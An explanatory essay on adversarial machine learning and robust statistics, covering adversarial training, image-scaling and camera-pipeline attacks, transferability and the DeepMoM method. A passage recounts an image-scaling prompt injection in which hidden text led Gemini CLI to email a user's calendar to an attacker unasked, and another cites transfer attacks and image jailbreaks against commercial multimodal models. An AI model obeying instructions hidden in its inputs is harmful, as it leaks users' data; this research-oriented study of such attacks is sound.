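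They also built a non-random subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The subspace had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the picture. Adding a faint combination of these words to the picture made a network classify it as "pineapple", even though the altered picture looked the same as the original.

### Why is the boundary so close?

The factor √d compares the opponent with noise, but it doesn't determine whether either will succeed. If the nearest boundary were far enough away, an opponent 55 times as efficient as noise would still fail. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the boundary's closeness to the network's near-linear behaviour. Designers build networks largely from linear parts because those are easier to train, and the effects of many small input changes then add up.

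A newer explanation concerns the shape of the region of images that a network assigns to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled these regions by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was more than 90 per cent sure of a class such as "cat". The resulting images mostly looked like noise to a person. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a single class vary in roughly 10 to 20. The paper argues that a region extending in nearly every direction will pass close to any picture, including pictures of dogs.

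Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have class regions of lower dimension, and found this pattern across 18 networks. This correlation could also arise if training for robustness changes both the robustness and the dimension. To argue for a causal link, they offer a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises, the average squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The lower figure is a distance of about 7, but a change of 8/255 in every value has a length of only 1.7, so the drop in this model is not enough by itself to put the region within the opponent's reach. Either way, I would not treat the two explanations as rivals.

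An opponent can cause an error with a small change because the input lies close to a decision boundary. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't cross that boundary because, in an input with many dimensions, only a small part of the noise points toward it.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the defender's side of the zero-sum game. It looks for the weights that solve

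minimise over w: max ℓ(f(x₁ + δ₁; w), y₁) + … + max ℓ(f(xₙ + δₙ; w), yₙ),

where each maximum runs over the changes δᵢ within the budget. Mądry and colleagues made this min-max problem the standard way to think about attack and defence together. In practice, the builders attack each batch of training pictures with projected gradient descent, keep the original labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. They then attack the next batch with the new weights.

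For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Write y = +1 for "stop" and y = −1 for anything else. The worst-case loss on a picture is then

log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) − y · s(x))).

In the worked example, the opponent's shift of 96.4 came from the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training subtracts this shift from every picture's margin, so the classifier does well only if its margins are large compared with that sum.

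Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both clean pictures and pictures altered by the one-step attack. On handwritten digits, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, while training on random noise of the same size barely helped.

One-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the single-step attack used in training but remains defenceless against better attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), plain one-step training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 produced a network that classified about 62 per cent of test pictures correctly under attack, a measure called robust accuracy. With a budget of 8/255, the network classified 85 per cent of clean pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*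 (2026), a strong one-step method still collapsed in about half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard, after which a small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45 per cent. Training with ten-step attacks is safer, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each round takes about nine times as much computation.

### Robust accuracy today

Measuring true robust accuracy would require checking every change within the budget. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly, so the published figure is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are refined versions of projected gradient descent, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, the Square Attack,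 needs no gradients. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* ranks defended networks by accuracy under AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in four of the leaderboard's categories with ordinary networks. The most robust entries for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under L∞ budgets use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024). The method filters out small variations in the internal features of a network that has already been adversarially trained.

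| Network | Data and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, tested by Salvatore and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| *MeanSparse* | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reached 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same budget, against the attacks of the time. Defences have improved since then, but progress has slowed, and the newest entry that Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Defended networks are also less accurate on clean pictures than the best ordinary networks, which correctly classify 99.5 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 91 per cent of clean ImageNet pictures. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Defended CIFAR-10 networks lost an average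 of 12 percentage points of clean accuracy when Bunzel compared them with the best ordinary network, but 7.6 points when the comparison was with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images each. Extrapolating from the results, they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching this level with present methods would take an infeasible amount of computing power.

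Some of the remaining failures may occur because the attacked pictures no longer clearly show the labelled object. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. The people also got many of them wrong, and their average accuracy was about 90 per cent, assuming they would have recognised all the other pictures. The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. In those cases, a change of 8/255 violated the assumption that every change within the budget preserves the true label. The study was small, with three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 as judges, so 727 is a rough figure. Leaving those pictures out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, but the network still fails on 1,902 pictures that the judges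 could mostly recognise.

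## What ties an attack to one particular pipeline?

Huang and Lederer assume an opponent who exploits weaknesses in specific deep-learning pipelines. Gradient attacks seem to fit this description because they use the gradients of one trained network. But taken literally, the description would mean that an altered picture does little harm after a change of camera, resizing program or network weights. Researchers have tested all of these changes, and some protect much better than others.

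### One camera and not another

Each pixel on a camera's sensor measures light through a single colour filter. An image signal processor, often a dedicated chip, then fills in the missing colours, removes noise and sharpens the result. Two different processors turn the same raw data into slightly different pictures. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) used these differences to fool a classifier that received images from one processor, while the same classifier still gave the right answer with images from other processors.

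The chips are proprietary, so an opponent can't compute slopes through them. Phan and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate each chip, using pairs of raw inputs and finished pictures. The imitation's pictures looked right, but its slopes were too inaccurate for the attack. They therefore attacked the imitation, ran the altered raw data through the real chip, and trained the imitation further on what came out. With the improved imitations, they looked for a change δ to the raw data x that would solve

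minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + ℓ(f₁(x + δ), f₁(x)) + … + ℓ(f_T(x + δ), f_T(x)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is the targeted processor followed by the classifier, and t is the wrong class the opponent wants. The chains f₁ to f_T use the same classifier after other processors. The first term pushes the targeted camera's prediction towards t, while the remaining terms penalise any change in the probabilities from the other cameras.

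Phan and colleagues showed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a monitor and captured them with a camera. They added the corruption to the raw data and passed the result to two commercial chips and two simple software processors. The classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 92.2 to 98.2 per cent of cases on the targeted processor, but misclassified at most 4.8 per cent on the others.

An attack on one camera can also fool similar cameras unless the opponent deliberately designs it to spare them. When the researchers left out the terms that protect the other cameras, between 14.5 and 94.3 per cent of the attacks also fooled another processor. The highest figure came from two software processors that differ only in a smoothing filter.

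Few real opponents could alter the raw data between the sensor and the chip. In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues instead altered the picture on the monitor. They used two lenses with the same chip and targeted one of them. The attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on the targeted lens and less than 10 per cent on the other. But the camera stood on a tripod facing the screen, and the imitation had learned the whole path from screen to finished picture. A camera on a moving car would presumably be much harder to attack this way.

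Defenders can also use the processor. In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) convert an incoming picture back into estimated raw data and process it again before classifying it. They report that this works better than earlier ways of cleaning up the input. The method doesn't require retraining the classifier, which suggests that the corruption depends on fine detail that a second round of processing disturbs.

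### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many networks accept images of only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the pipeline has to shrink larger photographs. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, attacked only this step. One of their images shows a sheep at full size and a wolf after shrinking, and the classifier labels it "White Wolf".

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explain how this is possible. A program that shrinks images computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels inside a small window, then moves the window along. If the steps are longer than the window is wide, the program skips the pixels in between. In their example, a row of nine pixels shrinks to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six old pixels have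 no effect.

Suppose that the picture shrinks by a factor β in each direction and that the window is σ pixels wide. The share r of pixels that count is then limited by

r ≤ (σ/β)².

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies single pixels, so σ = 1. When it shrinks a photograph from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224, β is 10 and the program reads one pixel in a hundred. An opponent can set those pixels to show a wolf and leave the other 99 per cent showing a sheep. For methods that average several pixels, the opponent solves

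minimise ‖Δ‖₂ over Δ, subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ,

where S is the large sheep picture, T is the small wolf picture and τ is a small tolerance. Here the result is fixed instead of the budget, and the opponent looks for the smallest change that produces it. A few pixels may change a great deal, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't describe this opponent.

The formula doesn't include the network, and even a network with perfect robust accuracy would output "wolf", because its input is a picture of a wolf. The opponent needs to know only the scaling method and the final size. Xiao and colleagues found both for commercial image-recognition services that kept them secret. They considered 600 combinations of 100 sizes, two software libraries and three scaling methods. Each probe image hid four small animal pictures, each visible under only one combination, so 150 probes covered them all. They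 then made 935 attack images from photographs without sheep. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent classified every one as a sheep or goat, though the results on Microsoft's Azure were less clear-cut.

Whether people notice a scaling attack depends heavily on the scaling software. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people. With two common libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, people missed most of the hidden pictures once the photograph shrank by a factor of more than five. A third library, Pillow, widens its window as the factor grows, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. Every pixel then affects the result, so the opponent has to change far more of the photograph, and people always noticed the hidden picture. Replacing one library with another can therefore expose an attack that changing the network would not stop.

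The same trick can hide poisoning. According to *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), an opponent can alter a training picture so that its content changes only after downscaling. Someone who checks the full-size training pictures may find nothing wrong.

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits hid written instructions in pictures that look harmless to users. When a user uploads one to an AI assistant, shrinking it reveals the text, which the model treats as a command. One target was Gemini CLI, a tool for using Google's Gemini model from the command line. In the demonstration, the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. It didn't ask the user first because the researchers had connected it to other services through a default configuration that approved every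 action automatically.

Trail of Bits also succeeded against Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark, among others. The company gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how reliably. The team identified each system's scaling method by sending test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and looking for the distortions that each method leaves. This preparation was specific to each target, but the payload was ordinary text that any capable model could read.

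### One perturbation, many networks

Swapping the network protects less than one might expect, because perturbations computed on one network often fool others. This property, called transferability, makes it useful for an attacker to practise on a substitute model. Some perturbations are also universal, meaning that one pattern works on many pictures.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested both properties together. They trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. They then computed a single pattern that made one or more of the networks assign 20 pictures of one class to another class. The pattern worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the networks not used to compute it. This is a fairly easy kind of transfer, since the networks shared a design and training data. The smallest L∞ budget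 was also large, at 0.25, which is about eight times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

When Gupta and colleagues changed the numbers inside a network instead of the picture, the attack worked on that network but mostly failed on the others. A simplified model shows why. Suppose a network turns a picture x into a list φ(x) of H internal numbers and computes the score w · φ(x). A second network that applies the same rotation Q to both φ(x) and w gives the same score for every picture, so any change to the picture harms both networks equally. But if the opponent takes the change δ that works best on the first network's internal numbers and adds it to each network's internal numbers, the first score moves by w · δ and the second by (Qw) · δ.

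For a random rotation, the ratio of the two effects averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√H, or about 0.04 with 512 internal numbers. The carefully computed change is a random direction for the second network, so it loses its advantage for the same reason that random noise does little harm. Real networks don't compute identical functions, so the model explains why attacks on pictures can transfer but doesn't predict how often they will.

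### Fragile features that networks share

Two networks could agree on a wrong answer because both have learned the same pattern from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

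E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the opponent has made the worst change within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Useful features that fail the second test are non-robust. One example might be a faint texture in photographs that people can't see but that really does distinguish cats from dogs. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

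To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture of, for example, a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They altered and relabelled the entire training set in this way, so that nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

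| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class moved to a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the more demanding test because the visible features there consistently point to the wrong answer. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify dogs in ordinary photographs as cats. To do well on ordinary photographs, it has to learn from the faint changes and give them more weight than the visible animal.

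This result makes it harder to divide samples into good and bad. A person checking the labels would put the contamination fraction η near 100 per cent, yet the network still learned a good deal about the correct classes from the data. Whether a sample is informative can depend on which features the learner is able to use.

To examine transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the version of the same data with fixed new labels. Designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often, after ordinary training, by the original network's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if shared fragile features cause transfer.

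### Errors peculiar to one network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that shared features can't explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built examples designed not to transfer and found that a network couldn't learn the ordinary task from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Training on their relabelled data gave accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, somewhat below the original figures. With examples chosen not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the same as guessing.

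Crawford and colleagues call these non-transferring examples adversarial bugs, which exploit flaws specific to one set of trained weights. To see how common they are, the group attacked one network and measured how far the average output of four others moved. These four had the same design and training data as the first but different starting weights. In the table, a successful attack counts as a likely bug if the average moved by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes.

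| L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Likely bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

An opponent with a very small budget therefore depends heavily on the quirks of one network. At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack also affects that network's siblings. The bugs are also easily undone by random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which returned about 86 per cent of the non-transferring examples to their correct class but left about 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples misclassified.

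Another result challenges the idea that fragile features belong to the data. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set meant to contain mainly robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network's robust accuracy was 42.2 per cent against perturbations of size 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network reached 61.6 per cent. Their analysis suggests that the new network had learned fragile features from the supposedly robust pictures. If so, the data set limits which features are available, but how the network processes pictures helps determine which ones it learns.

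### Attacks on commercial multimodal models

Opponents can now use transfer attacks on commercial language models that accept images, without access to their weights. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) shows altered images that led versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to describe a different image chosen by the opponent. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports further improvements, particularly against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

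Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use five openly available models that turn pictures into lists of features. They alter a picture, by up to 16/255 per colour value, until its features resemble those of the target picture in all five models. At each step they make darker, brighter and differently tinted copies and average the gradients over them, so the result depends less on how an unknown system prepares its images. The attack worked better than earlier ones on both open and commercial models. The 16/255 limit is twice the usual 8/255, so the changes may be easier to notice.

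Whether an attack transfers still depends on the opponent's goal. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which researchers tried to make images that would get models to answer harmful requests they normally refuse. The images worked on the models used to create them but not on others. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because many such systems pass a picture to the language model as a set of internal numbers, which differ from model to model. An attack that makes a model describe a picture falsely may transfer more easily, because the opponent only has to make the image-processing part of the system treat the picture like a different one, and those parts have much in common across models.

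### What depends on the pipeline, and what on the data?

At the usual limits on perturbation size, the direction of a perturbation depends largely on features that networks trained on similar data tend to share. The exact weights matter most when the limit is very small. The camera and the scaling program determine what reaches the network, and they are the only parts the opponent needs to know for a scaling attack. Even these may not be unique to one system, since thousands of pipelines use the same few scaling methods.

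Huang and Lederer's phrase "specific deep-learning pipelines" therefore describes how an opponent prepares an attack better than which systems it affects. Phan and colleagues had to add terms to their formula to keep their attack from affecting the other cameras, while Jia and colleagues varied brightness and colour so that theirs would work on systems they couldn't inspect. The opponent partly chooses how specific an attack is, and a picture made to fool one system may also fool others the opponent has never heard of.

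## How do statisticians model bad data, and how do their methods cope with it?

Statisticians usually describe bad data by how much of it there may be and how wrong it may be, regardless of its cause. Huang and Lederer's "good" and "bad" samples come from this tradition. The 2024 survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* lists causes of contamination ranging from a curator's mistakes to data poisoning, and uses the same models for all of them. The models differ mainly in how much freedom they give an imagined adversary.

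### From random noise to strong contamination

In the easiest case, the statistician knows how the errors arise. Suppose labellers confuse "stop" and "speed limit" at random in 10 per cent of pictures, and 42 per cent of a large collection is labelled "stop". If the true share is p, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.42, so p is 40 per cent. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a textbook chapter, notes that errors from a well-understood source are little more than another parameter in the model. But if the labellers were wrong half the time, the labels would carry no information.

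Data can also distort an estimate without containing any mistakes. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of incomes, extreme values are common enough for a few of them to dominate an average. A statistician may then assume only that the variance is finite.

Peter Huber's model of 1964 doesn't require any knowledge of how the errors arise. Under Huber contamination, each sample comes from the mixture

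(1 − η)P + ηQ,

where P is the distribution of good samples, Q can be any distribution at all, and η is the contamination fraction. Random label noise is the special case in which Q is P with the labels swapped. The adversary here is sample-oblivious: they may choose Q with full knowledge of P, but they must do so before anyone draws the sample. Li and Neykov, in *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints*, point out that the number of bad samples is ηn only on average, so an unlucky data set can contain more.

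A stronger adversary may replace P with any distribution within a total variation distance of η. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The adversary can move a chosen part of P, such as the lowest 5 per cent of readings, somewhere else. Huber's adversary can add bad samples but can't choose which good ones disappear. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, therefore rank the total-variation model as strictly stronger.

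Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects n good samples and replaces up to ηn of them with anything. The statistician then receives the data without knowing which samples changed. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, show that this model and the total-variation model become identical with infinite data, so seeing the samples can help the adversary only when the data set is finite.

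Computer scientists developed similar models for learning from labelled examples. In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985 and Michael Kearns and Ming Li later analysed, each example has an independent probability η of coming from an adversary. The adversary can supply any input with any label, knowing the correct rule and the learner's progress so far, but can't choose which good examples are replaced. *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (Mukhoty, Dey and Kar, 2022) describes a "partially adaptive" adversary with a similar restriction, who must choose which labels to corrupt before seeing the data but sees all of it before choosing the wrong labels.

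| Model | What the adversary chooses | Can they pick which good samples go? | Do they see the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Nothing | No | No |
| Huber contamination | The distribution of bad samples | No | No |
| Total variation | Any distribution within η of the true one | Yes, in advance | No |
| Malicious noise | Each bad example | No | Yes, as it arrives |
| Strong contamination | Up to ηn replacements | Yes | Yes |

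Malicious noise is stronger than Huber contamination and weaker than strong contamination, apart from the random number of bad examples. It can't be ranked against the total-variation model, because each adversary can do something the other can't. A later model, nasty noise, also lets the adversary choose which examples to corrupt. Diakonikolas and Kane describe strong contamination as the counterpart of nasty noise for data without labels.

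*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any deterministic method that copes with strong contamination also copes with heavy tails, which involve no adversary, in the sense that it very rarely fails. This is because, if the method succeeds on two-thirds of all clean data sets whatever the adversary does to them, and n is large, almost all the remaining data sets differ from one of these in fewer than ηn samples. Each could therefore be a corrupted version of a data set on which the method succeeds, so the method must succeed on it too.

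All these models except heavy tails limit the share of bad samples. Zhu and colleagues also study a model in which every sample may be slightly wrong, as when a badly calibrated instrument shifts all its readings. This model limits the average distance that the samples move, so the mean can't move further than that. This limit is the closest statistical counterpart to the perturbation budget ε, although ε limits the change to each input separately.

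### One hundred readings

Suppose that a thermometer gives 100 readings of exactly 10 degrees, and someone replaces five of them with 1,000. The mean rises to

(95 × 10 + 5 × 1,000)/100 = 59.5.

The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is still 10. If the five readings were a million each, the mean would exceed 50,000 and the median would still be 10. Mukhoty and colleagues define a method's breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted data at which its error stays bounded. The mean's breakdown point is zero, since a single reading can move it any distance, while the median's is almost half.

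Real readings vary, so the median does move a little. If good readings follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and η is 0.05, about 950 of 1,000 readings are good under Huber contamination. The adversary does the most damage by putting the other 50 far above them. The median of all 1,000 is then roughly the 500th lowest good reading. This is the 52.6th percentile of the good distribution, which lies 0.066σ above the true mean.

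An adversary who can choose which readings to corrupt replaces the 50 lowest with 50 very high ones. The new median is the reading that was originally the 550th lowest of 1,000, which is at the 55th percentile, 0.126σ above the true mean.

The shift nearly doubles because the adversary can choose to delete low readings. Under Huber contamination, bad readings also replace good ones, but the replaced readings are random, so they are as likely to be high as low. The table gives the largest shifts for a very large Gaussian sample, including those from an adversary who can only delete readings.

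| What the adversary does to 5 per cent | Largest shift of the median | Largest shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Adds bad readings (Huber) | 0.066σ | Unlimited |
| Deletes chosen good readings | 0.063σ | 0.109σ |
| Replaces chosen good readings | 0.126σ | Unlimited |

Collecting more readings doesn't remove this error. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that if two distributions are within a total variation distance of 2η, an adversary who may replace samples can turn both into the same mixture, halfway between them. When η is 0.05, the adversary can do this to two Gaussians whose means are 0.251σ apart. A statistician who sees only the mixture can't tell which Gaussian is the true one, so any estimate of the mean must be wrong by at least half the gap, 0.126σ, for one of the two. The median's worst error is exactly that large, so no other method has a better worst case. For Huber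 contamination, the same argument gives 0.066σ, which the median also matches.

Data with many dimensions are much harder to protect. For pictures with 3,072 colour values each, one could take the median of each value separately. If Huber's adversary shifts every one of these medians by 0.066σ, the combined error is √3,072 × 0.066σ, or about 3.7σ. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the error of most natural extensions of the median grows by this factor of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The Tukey median, which takes every direction in the data into account, avoids this factor, but it is NP-hard to compute.

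Discarding suspicious samples one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical good sample lies about 55σ from the mean, so a bad sample at the same distance looks ordinary. If 5 per cent of the samples all lie at one point that far away, they move the mean by about 2.8σ. The group is easy to notice because it raises the variance in that direction from σ² to about 147σ². Since 2016, researchers have used clues of this kind to build efficient methods whose error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. *Lecture 15* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Sam Hopkins, calls this progress a breakthrough and includes clustering among the tasks that now have efficient methods with proofs.

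### Median-of-means

Huang and Lederer build on a simpler method, median-of-means. The statistician splits n samples into K blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of the K averages. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) traces the method to two independent works of the 1980s, one by Nemirovsky and Yudin and the other by Jerrum and colleagues.

The method was attractive at first because it copes with heavy tails. A bound in *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course on robust learning theory, implies that if the samples have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

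|estimate − μ| ≤ 2σ√(K/n), with probability at least 1 − e^(−K/8).

By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of one block is off by more than twice its standard deviation at most a quarter of the time. The median of the block averages is off by that much only if at least half of them are, which becomes very unlikely as the number of blocks, K, grows. With 10,000 samples in 80 blocks, the error is at most 0.18σ except in about one case in 22,000. For the ordinary mean, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 1.48σ at the same level of confidence.

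Using enough blocks can also protect against outliers. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) requires at least twice as many blocks as outliers, since each outlier can spoil at most one block. In the thermometer example, 20 blocks of five readings meet this condition. The five bad readings spoil at most five blocks, so the median of the block averages is 10.

With only five blocks of 20, the method usually fails. A single bad reading raises a block's average to (19 × 10 + 1,000)/20 = 59.5, and three blocks with bad readings are enough to shift the median. If the split is random, at least three blocks contain a bad reading about 92 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 59.5, the same as the ordinary mean.

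*Robust classification via MOM minimization* (2018) applies the idea to training. At each step, the method computes the loss on every block and adjusts the model using only the block with the median loss. *Distribution Estimation of Contaminated Data via DNN-based MoM-GANs* (2022) describes a similar use in networks that learn to generate new samples.

### How DeepMoM trains a network

DeepMoM trains two copies of a network together, with weights w and v. Only the first copy matters in the end, while the second acts as a challenger. At each step, the method draws a random batch of samples, equal to 15 per cent of the data, and splits it into b blocks. For every block k it then computes the average difference between the two losses:

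P_k = average over the block of [ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ; v), yᵢ)].

A positive P_k means that the challenger does better on that block. The method sorts these differences and selects the block with the median difference. It adjusts w to make this difference smaller, which lowers the first network's loss on the selected block. It then finds the median block again, using the new w, and adjusts v to make the difference larger, which lowers the challenger's loss. (The published pseudocode has the opposite sign in this last update, which looks like a misprint because the text describes a step that increases the difference.) The method then draws a new batch and continues for up to 20,000 steps.

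In symbols, DeepMoM looks for

minimise over w: max over v of the median of P₁, …, P_b.

A good solution is a network that no challenger can beat by much on the median block. When b = 1, there is only one block, so the challenger has no effect on the best w and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

An outlier has less influence on the difference between two networks' losses than on the loss of one network. Suppose one network predicts 10, the other predicts 11, and a bad sample has the value 1,000. The first network's squared error is 990², or 980,100, but the difference between the two squared errors is 990² − 989² = 1,979. This difference grows linearly with the outlier's value, while each squared error grows quadratically.

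### What the experiments found

Huang and Lederer first tried DeepMoM on real medical data. The task was to identify which of seven types of cancer each of 2,597 tissue samples came from, using 1,881 measurements of small RNA molecules per sample. Over ten splits into training and test data, DeepMoM averaged 91.49 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.12 per cent for the same kind of network with the usual cross-entropy loss.

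Huang and Lederer attribute the gap to heavy tails and other irregularities in parts of the data. The result can't confirm that explanation, because they added no corruption of their own and nobody knows which of these samples are bad. The ordinary network may also have been trained badly, since one of the two versions of logistic regression, a much simpler linear method, reached 84.37 per cent, six points higher than the network.

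Huang and Lederer had more control in their simulations. They used a network with random weights to generate the correct outputs, corrupted some of the data, and trained new networks on half of it. They measured each trained network's error against the correct function, so wrong outputs in the test half did not affect the measurement. The table shows errors for 1,000 samples, scaled so that DeepMoM's error on uncorrupted data is 1.

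| Corruption | DeepMoM | Absolute error | Huber loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 5% of outputs far too high | 1.22 | 12.09 | 7.36 | 17.42 |
| 25% of outputs far too high | 2.47 | 80.34 | 68.76 | 121.58 |
| 25% of inputs with added noise | 1.37 | 1.66 | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| Heavy-tailed noise on all outputs | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.83 |

The results for 1,600 and 2,000 samples, which used networks of other shapes, are similar with one exception. With 1,600 samples and the most heavy-tailed noise, DeepMoM's error was 1.99, against 1.81 for the Huber loss, although DeepMoM outperforms its competitors in all settings according to the caption for those results.

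That noise came from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has neither a mean nor a finite variance. The scores for squared error were 1.83, 3.93 and 2.05 in the three simulations, hardly worse than the 1.60, 3.62 and 2.05 without corruption, although such noise should have made them much worse. Perhaps the noise was small compared with the network's outputs. Either way, this part of the experiment is a weak test of protection against heavy tails.

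DeepMoM also had an advantage because Huang and Lederer chose its settings using the test data. They tried seven numbers of blocks, from 1 to 121, and reported the one with the lowest test error. They chose among six thresholds for the Huber loss in the same way, but squared and absolute error have no such setting. This probably explains some of DeepMoM's lead on uncorrupted data, where training with squared error gave an error 1.6 to 3.6 times as large even though there were no bad samples to avoid, but it can hardly explain the gap between 2.47 and 121.58.

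### Does the median block really avoid the bad samples?

Huang and Lederer say that taking the median over the blocks "removes the corruptions". This works only if most blocks are clean or nearly clean, which depends on the block size. The batches in their simulations contain 150 to 300 samples. With five blocks, the number they use to illustrate the algorithm's convergence, each block would have 30 to 60 samples. If 25 per cent of the samples are bad, a block of 30 has about one chance in 5,600 of being clean, and a block of 60 has about one in 31 million. The median block would then almost certainly contain bad samples, and they would typically make up about a quarter of it.

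At that level of contamination, only a block of one or two samples is more likely to be clean than not. The larger numbers of blocks do produce blocks this small. With 150 samples in 121 blocks, for example, every block but the last contains a single sample. The explanation could therefore be right for the best results in the table, but Huang and Lederer don't report which number of blocks produced them. If it was one of the largest, each update used only one or two samples from the batch. That fits poorly with the claim that DeepMoM uses the good samples efficiently, though different samples are used over thousands of steps.

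The explanation fits the classification experiment less well. The data were 1,000 points in the plane, arranged in a spiral with five classes. There were never more than 11 blocks, so each block had at least 13 samples.

| Wrong labels | DeepMoM | Cross-entropy | Chance that a block of 13 is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.6% | 100% |
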